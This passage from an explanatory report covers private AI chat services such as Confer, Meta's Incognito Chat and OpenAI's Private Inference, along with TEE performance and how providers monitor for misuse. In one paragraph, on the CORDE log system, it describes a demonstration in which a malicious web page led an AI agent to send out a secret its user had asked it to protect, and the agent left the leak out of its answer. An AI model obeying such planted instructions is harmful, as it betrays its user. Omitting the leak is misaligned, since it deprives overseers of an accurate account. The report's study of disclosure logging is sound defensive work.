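More than 100 companies helped design this, including large banks. Some have rules about who may see legal advice or unpublished financial information, so they wanted their own cleared staff to do the reviewing. A bank also has good reason to act on an alert about a stolen login or a dishonest trader.

The scheme is much less useful when the customer is the wrongdoer, because a fraudulent company would receive the alerts about its own fraud. OpenAI's method is better in that case because OpenAI also learns the category and severity.

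For the same reason, neither company's scheme transfers easily to Confer, where the customer is usually one person. If that person were committing fraud, an alert to their account would warn only them. A scheme that protects a bank's chats from Anthropic can also leave employees' chats open to the bank. If the woman with the MacBook asked an employer's Claude account whether to resign, the employer could store the question under its own keys, whereas on Confer she would keep the keys herself.

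### Disclosures the user can see

Shiina and colleagues at the company Acompany hold that some information will have to leave a private AI service and that users should be able to see all of it. Their system, CORDE, keeps a user's data inside a TEE by default. Before anything leaves, the software must "declare" it by recording the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can read. A separate TEE keeps the log, and the first TEE sends the data only after the log confirms the entry.

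The operator might try to hide an entry, so the log numbers each user's entries in order. When a user requests their entries, the log signs the latest number together with a new random value from the user, so the operator can't reuse an old answer. If the latest number is 12 and entry 7 is missing, the user's client reports an error. The client also checks that it is reading the same log the AI service writes to, because otherwise the operator could show users a second log that omits some entries.

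In a demonstration with invented data, a malicious web page tricked an AI agent into sending out a secret that its user had asked it to protect. The agent did not mention this in its answer, but the log recorded the outgoing request. A second agent inside the TEE then investigated and gave the operator a report that explained the cause without revealing the secret. The same kind of log would show Confer's users which words a web search sends out.

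The log slowed tasks by only 0.44%. Over 723 test tasks on an NVIDIA H100, the average task took 154.34 seconds with CORDE and 153.66 without it. The model completed only 13% of the tasks either way, so this tested the log rather than a capable agent. All 13,402 outgoing requests matched an entry in the log.

CORDE does not prevent disclosures, and someone has to read the log to discover them. It also assumes that the TEE's hardware is secure, so an operator with an interposer or a forged quote could defeat it. Shiina and colleagues did not test it on safety alerts. Logging an account ban tells the banned user nothing new, but if the operator reported a planned attack, the police would not want the suspect to read about it in the log. Delaying the entry would solve that problem but allow the secrecy CORDE was designed to prevent.

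The table shows who learns what under each method when it works as described.

| Method | What the operator learns | What anyone else learns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary monitoring | The chats its staff review | The police may receive chats or account details |
| Refusals by the model | Nothing | Nothing |
| A check inside the TEE | Nothing, or that an account broke a rule | Nothing |
| Private Safety Processing | An alert's category and severity | The business customer gets the full alert |
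| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Its staff need not see any chats | The business customer gets the alerts and can hold the chats |
| CORDE | Whatever the software declares to it | The user sees every declaration, and outside recipients see what they receive |

### What Confer can do about misuse

Confer can't enforce rules for its users by reading their chats, but its models may refuse some requests. It can also close an account on evidence from outside the chat, such as a stolen payment card, an implausible number of messages or a complaint from a victim. The limits on free use make large-scale abuse slower or more expensive.

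Child abuse images are the hardest case. American law requires providers to report such material when they learn of it, but not to search for it. Confer's app accepts photos, but Confer can't see them, so it can't learn what they show. A check inside the TEE could block known images, but reporting the user would require releasing some information from the TEE and making an exception to the promise in the client that Confer can't hand over chats.

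Confer's current models are open-weight, and people can already run such models at home with no provider watching, which limits how much danger Confer adds. A private service that offered a frontier model would give people unobserved access they could not otherwise get, so it would need better safeguards than Confer does.

### What would settle the question

To show what their monitoring achieves, OpenAI and Anthropic could start by publishing how many conversations people review, how many users the companies refer to the police, and how many of those referrals turn out to be justified. Tumbler Ridge is one extreme case, and a policy that affects every user needs better evidence than that.

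Researchers could test Marlinspike's alternative on cases from the labs' threat reports by giving narrow models only the general model's behaviour and counting how many offenders this exposed. If it exposed most of them, the argument for scoring users would be much weaker.

Some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business customers will use the new schemes while others stay with ordinary monitoring, so both companies will soon have the data to compare the two directly. If the automated systems catch about as much serious misuse without the provider's staff reading chats, it will be hard to justify letting staff read those customers' chats. For private individuals, somebody would have to run a similar trial with checks inside a TEE, and publish how often the checks missed real misuse and how often they led to an account being wrongly closed.

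## Whether private chat can reach the strongest models and most users

Confer began with open-weight models because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameters of their frontier models secret, and Confer can't run one of those models unless its developer agrees. Open-weight models are less capable than frontier models, so someone who moves a conversation from ChatGPT to Confer gives up some quality in return for privacy.

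In principle, a developer could let Confer run a frontier model without revealing its weights. A TEE can hide weights from the server's owner just as it hides prompts. The developer could encrypt the weights and release the key only to a virtual machine with an approved measurement. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists the security of weights as a benefit of such systems. But an operator with an interposer might be able to copy the weights, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of training and fine-tuning alone at tens of millions of dollars. Developers are more likely to offer private inference themselves, on servers they control.

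### A laptop, a private server and a frontier service

Phala's page *Private Inference* lists models that several companies offered in TEEs in November 2026. The models include GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B. Qwen3.8 27B has 27 billion parameters and fits on a good laptop, so comparing it on a laptop and on a server can show what a user gains from the server.

A computer reads the model's parameters from memory to produce each token, and with a single user this reading usually limits the speed. A laptop might read 120 gigabytes a second and store each parameter in half a byte, which loses some accuracy. An H100 GPU reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second and has room for two bytes per parameter.

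```
laptop:  27 billion × 0.5 bytes = 13.5 GB
         120 ÷ 13.5             ≈ 9 tokens per second
H100:    27 billion × 2 bytes   = 54 GB
         3,350 ÷ 54             ≈ 62 tokens per second
```

These are upper limits, and real systems are somewhat slower. A token is about three-quarters of a word, so the laptop would produce nearly seven words a second. Chrapek and colleagues take five words a second as the average reading speed, so even the laptop could produce text faster than the average person reads.

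But recent models often reason at length before they answer. If the woman with the MacBook asks how to negotiate her notice period and the model writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning, she waits more than five minutes on the laptop, or 48 seconds on the H100, before the answer starts.

| | Model on a laptop | Open-weight model in a TEE | Frontier model on an ordinary service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Qwen3.8 27B, compressed | GLM 5.3 or Qwen3.8 27B | The models behind ChatGPT and Claude |
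| Quality | Lowest | Better with the larger models | Highest |
| Wait for 3,000 tokens of reasoning | Over 5 minutes | Under a minute for the 27B model | Varies by model and load |
| Who else might read the chat | Someone who gets into the laptop | Someone who defeats the chip or the software | The operator, under its own rules |

Someone who is satisfied with a 27-billion-parameter model has a good reason to run it at home, where there is no remote server to verify. Confer has a better case with the largest open-weight models, which are too big for an ordinary laptop. The gap between those models and the frontier may hardly matter for advice about a raise. It matters more when someone uploads a long medical file and wants the model to notice something their doctors missed, and that is also the kind of file people least want a company to read.

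### What the protection costs in speed

A TEE slows the model only slightly. Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich found that the H100's confidential mode reduced throughput, the number of tokens a machine produces in a given time, by 4–8%. In the example above, 62 tokens per second would fall to 57–60, and the woman would wait two to five seconds longer.

An operator that needed 100 ordinary GPUs would need 105 to 109 confidential ones for the same work. This overhead explains little of Confer's launch price of $35 a month. Even if Confer had spent all $35 on GPU time, an 8% performance loss would have accounted for only $2.80.

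The loss is small because most of the work stays inside the GPU. Once the weights are in its memory, the GPU reads them at full speed. Only the data that crosses between the processor and the GPU needs encrypting, and a 500-token prompt is about two kilobytes, while the weights are 54 gigabytes. Chrapek and colleagues found that the loss shrank as they gave the GPU longer inputs and more requests at once, probably because the GPU then did more computation for each transfer.

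A poor set-up can lose far more performance. If the model is too big for the GPU's memory, the server may have to move weights back and forth across the encrypted connection while the user waits. The user also waits if the server keeps the results of earlier work in the CPU's memory and fetches them across that connection for each new token.

The ETH Zurich group saw a similar effect when it ran Meta's Llama 2 without a GPU, in a confidential virtual machine on Intel server processors. On one processor, the TEE added 5% to 11% overhead, part of which came from the virtual machine itself. On two processors, the overhead was 12% to 24%. The link between the processors encrypts everything that crosses it, and Intel's drivers could not reliably keep data in the memory closest to the processor that needed it. The largest version of Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, did not fit in one processor's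 memory and generated text more slowly than people read.

This is a concern for frontier models, which usually run on many GPUs that exchange data constantly. Meta's system leaves the connections between its GPUs unencrypted, as Barczentewicz noted, which presumably makes it faster but gives someone inside the data centre another place to intercept data. The 4–8% figure therefore describes Confer's situation better than OpenAI's. The figure is also more than a year old, and NVIDIA has since released newer GPUs. Nobody appears to have published comparable measurements for a frontier model in a TEE.

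A service could run small models without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues found that processors with Intel's built-in matrix hardware can be cheaper than confidential H100s for some workloads, and users would then have one less manufacturer to trust. They also ran a whole document search system in a TEE along with the model, which reduced performance by about 7%. A private chatbot could therefore search a user's files without becoming noticeably slower.

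### Marlinspike's agreement with Meta

Marlinspike's best chance of combining private chat with a frontier model came from Meta. AIDIRECTORY's *Signal co-founder says Confer encryption will be added to Meta AI* dates his announcement to 17 March 2026. In the post, which Muffett quotes, he wrote that he would work to integrate Confer's privacy technology "so that it underpins Meta AI". Confer would stay independent. He also expected the technology to be part of later Meta products "beyond the basic chat paradigm", which probably means agents.

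Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, publicly supported the plan. The experts WIRED consulted were more cautious because of gaps in Confer's documentation.

Another objection concerns Meta's own record. *WhatsApp Incognito Chat Launches with Meta AI Private Processing*, a summary of WIRED's reporting, contrasts Meta's promise of private AI chats with its removal, during the same period, of the option to end-to-end encrypt Instagram messages. Even if cryptography prevents a company from reading past messages, the company can still withdraw the feature. Encryption was optional for Instagram conversations, and an optional feature is easier to withdraw than one that everybody uses.

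### Whose technology is in Incognito Chat

On 13 May, eight weeks after Marlinspike's announcement, Meta launched Incognito Chat on WhatsApp and in the Meta AI app. Public evidence suggests that the feature is based on Meta's earlier Private Processing system rather than on Marlinspike's work. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) describes the feature as "built on top of WhatsApp’s Private Processing technology", and Reuters also reported that the technology would power it. Meta had described Private Processing in April 2025, eight months before Marlinspike went public with Confer.

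The name "Private Inference" adds to the confusion. Marlinspike uses it for what Confer does, Trail of Bits uses it for WhatsApp's system, and OpenAI has since used it for a product of its own. Marlinspike may have advised Meta or contributed code before May, but neither he nor Meta appears to have identified any part of Incognito Chat as Confer's.

Quartz (2026) reports that WhatsApp's earlier private features, such as message summaries, ran on compact models, while Incognito Chat uses Muse Spark (which Quartz calls "Llama Spark"), a larger model that Meta released in April. This is the clearest sign so far that a private service for the general public can offer its developer's newest model. At launch, though, Incognito Chat accepted only text, and Cathcart said it would decline or redirect some lines of questioning.

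In WIRED's *WhatsApp Adds Meta AI Chats That Are Built to Be Fully Private*, Cathcart agreed that running everything on the user's phone would be best for privacy, but justified using a server because the models benefit from ever more computing power. He described WhatsApp's work as finding other options when the perfect solution is "very hard to use". Meta says WhatsApp can see only that an account has used the feature, but WIRED concluded that users would have to trust Meta as they do when they send WhatsApp messages. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's criticism of TEEs implies that they have to trust Meta rather more than they do for messages.

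Meta promised outside review of Incognito Chat so that others could check the code it shipped. In August, TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) still listed questions for outsiders to answer, including some about the transparency log.

As of early December 2026, Meta did not appear to have released a product that it said contained Confer's technology. Meta could still use Confer's methods for storing encrypted chat history and making the server image reproducible. If Meta introduced a saved private history that users unlock with a passkey, that would be a good sign that the agreement had led Meta to use Confer's technology.

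Incognito Chat also lacks the default encryption that Marlinspike hoped for. WhatsApp encrypts personal messages automatically, but users have to choose to open an incognito chat. WhatsApp has billions of users, so if even one in a hundred did this, tens of millions of people would have private AI chats. Most would still be using a chatbot whose conversations Meta can read, including many who assume that everything on WhatsApp has the same protection.

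### OpenAI's Private Inference

OpenAI is trying to offer private inference on frontier models, starting with businesses. It presented Private Inference at its developer conference on 29 September 2026, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). On 25 November, Altman announced that a small group of customers had begun testing it. OpenAI says the system keeps prompts and responses encrypted while it processes them on isolated, attested hardware. The model presumably still works on readable text inside the protected chips, as it does in Confer's TEE.

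The product is an alpha, or early test version, that customers use through OpenAI's programming interface. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI had not announced a price or set a date for a general release, and was adding more confidential computing capacity before that release. Faisal quotes Shekar, the employee leading the work, calling the test a first step toward "private intelligence for everyone".

The pilot supports the engineering side of Marlinspike's view that the makers of ChatGPT and Claude could build private services. It does not yet show that OpenAI could afford to run all of ChatGPT this way, or that answers would arrive as quickly as users expect.

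OpenAI chose businesses for the test. It already doesn't train on their data by default, so it loses no training material when it can no longer read their chats. It would lose training material if it did the same for consumers who haven't opted out of training. People who confide in ChatGPT about a divorce or a diagnosis may therefore have to wait longest for private chat.

Christakis and Swire identify the same trade-off in Meta's design, which limits both training and the model's memory of earlier conversations. Confer saves chat history, so the limit on memory isn't absolute, but a private service has to give up the training data.

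Companies might also accept that loss because of what Christakis and Swire call "no knowledge, no liability". If a company cannot know what a user wrote, a court may find it harder to blame the company for failing to act. That might appeal to cautious company lawyers after the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, but legislators might see it as an excuse and require checks inside the TEE.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards compete for some of the same customers. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic doesn't charge for them, but businesses pay their own cloud provider for storage and traffic. 凤凰网 sees both companies' products as part of a move from promises to systems that customers can verify, and expects some businesses to require such systems before they buy. But Anthropic's scheme mainly determines who stores and reviews the chats, so it can't replace a TEE that isolates them while the model runs.

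### Whether Confer still has a market

Work at other companies largely supports Marlinspike's technical choice. Meta, Apple and Google have built services on the idea that a server can process a chat its operator can't read, and OpenAI is now testing one. They did not get the idea from Confer, though. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, from late 2025, reports that Apple, Google and Meta already had such systems in production.

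Meta and OpenAI have been slower to adopt the rest of what Marlinspike wants. By default, they can still read consumers' ordinary chats with Meta AI and ChatGPT. OpenAI pairs private inference with a safety system that sends the company signals about misuse. Neither company offers consumers a saved chat history that only the user can open, which Confer has had since its launch.

The spread of private AI chat may hurt Confer's business. People can open Incognito Chat in an app they already have, whereas Confer requires a new account, a suitable passkey and, for heavy use, a subscription. If OpenAI brought Private Inference to ordinary ChatGPT users, Confer would also be competing with a stronger model offered under a similar privacy promise.

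Signal's history gives some reason for hope. Signal survived even though WhatsApp adopted the Signal Protocol and has far more users, partly because some people did not want to rely on Meta. But choosing the smaller service doesn't make Signal users' conversations worse, because a message reads the same in either app. A chatbot's replies depend on its model, so a small company without a frontier model offers a worse product even if its privacy is better.

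Demand for private inference itself is hard to measure, and Phala's traffic may overstate it. Phala usually received tens of billions of tokens a day from OpenRouter, but its page shows only 648,000 for 11 November, when that flow stopped after the break-in. Many of those OpenRouter customers probably wanted a cheap or available copy of a model and had not chosen Phala for its TEE. Confer's subscribers have sought out a private service, but Confer does not appear to have published how many it has.

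Confer could still be useful as a small service for people who want a saved history, code they can rebuild and an operator other than Meta or OpenAI. A journalist protecting a source might accept a weaker model to get those things. Confer could also earn money from its technology instead of subscriptions, but the financial terms of its agreement with Meta do not appear to be public. Marlinspike might even consider it a success if Meta made private chat the default and Confer then closed.

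### What would show that private chat can spread

If Confer named its current models, researchers could compare them with a laptop model and a frontier model by giving them all the same questions and asking people to judge the answers without knowing which model wrote each one. Confer's reliance on open-weight models would be a small handicap if people rarely preferred the frontier model's answers on the personal matters Marlinspike talks about. If people usually preferred them, private chat would need the large developers to take part.

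OpenAI could largely settle the question of cost by publishing the price and speed of Private Inference and of its ordinary service for the same model. If the difference were close to the 4–8% measured on the H100, OpenAI would have little technical reason to withhold Private Inference from consumers. It would probably reserve the service for banks and hospitals if it cost 50% more.

The most informative figure from Meta would be the share of its AI chats that take place in incognito mode. A tiny share would suggest that people either don't want private AI or don't know it exists. Meta could test which by making the mode the default for a random group of users and counting how many switch it off. Meta and Marlinspike could also say which of Confer's components Meta has adopted and when users will get them.
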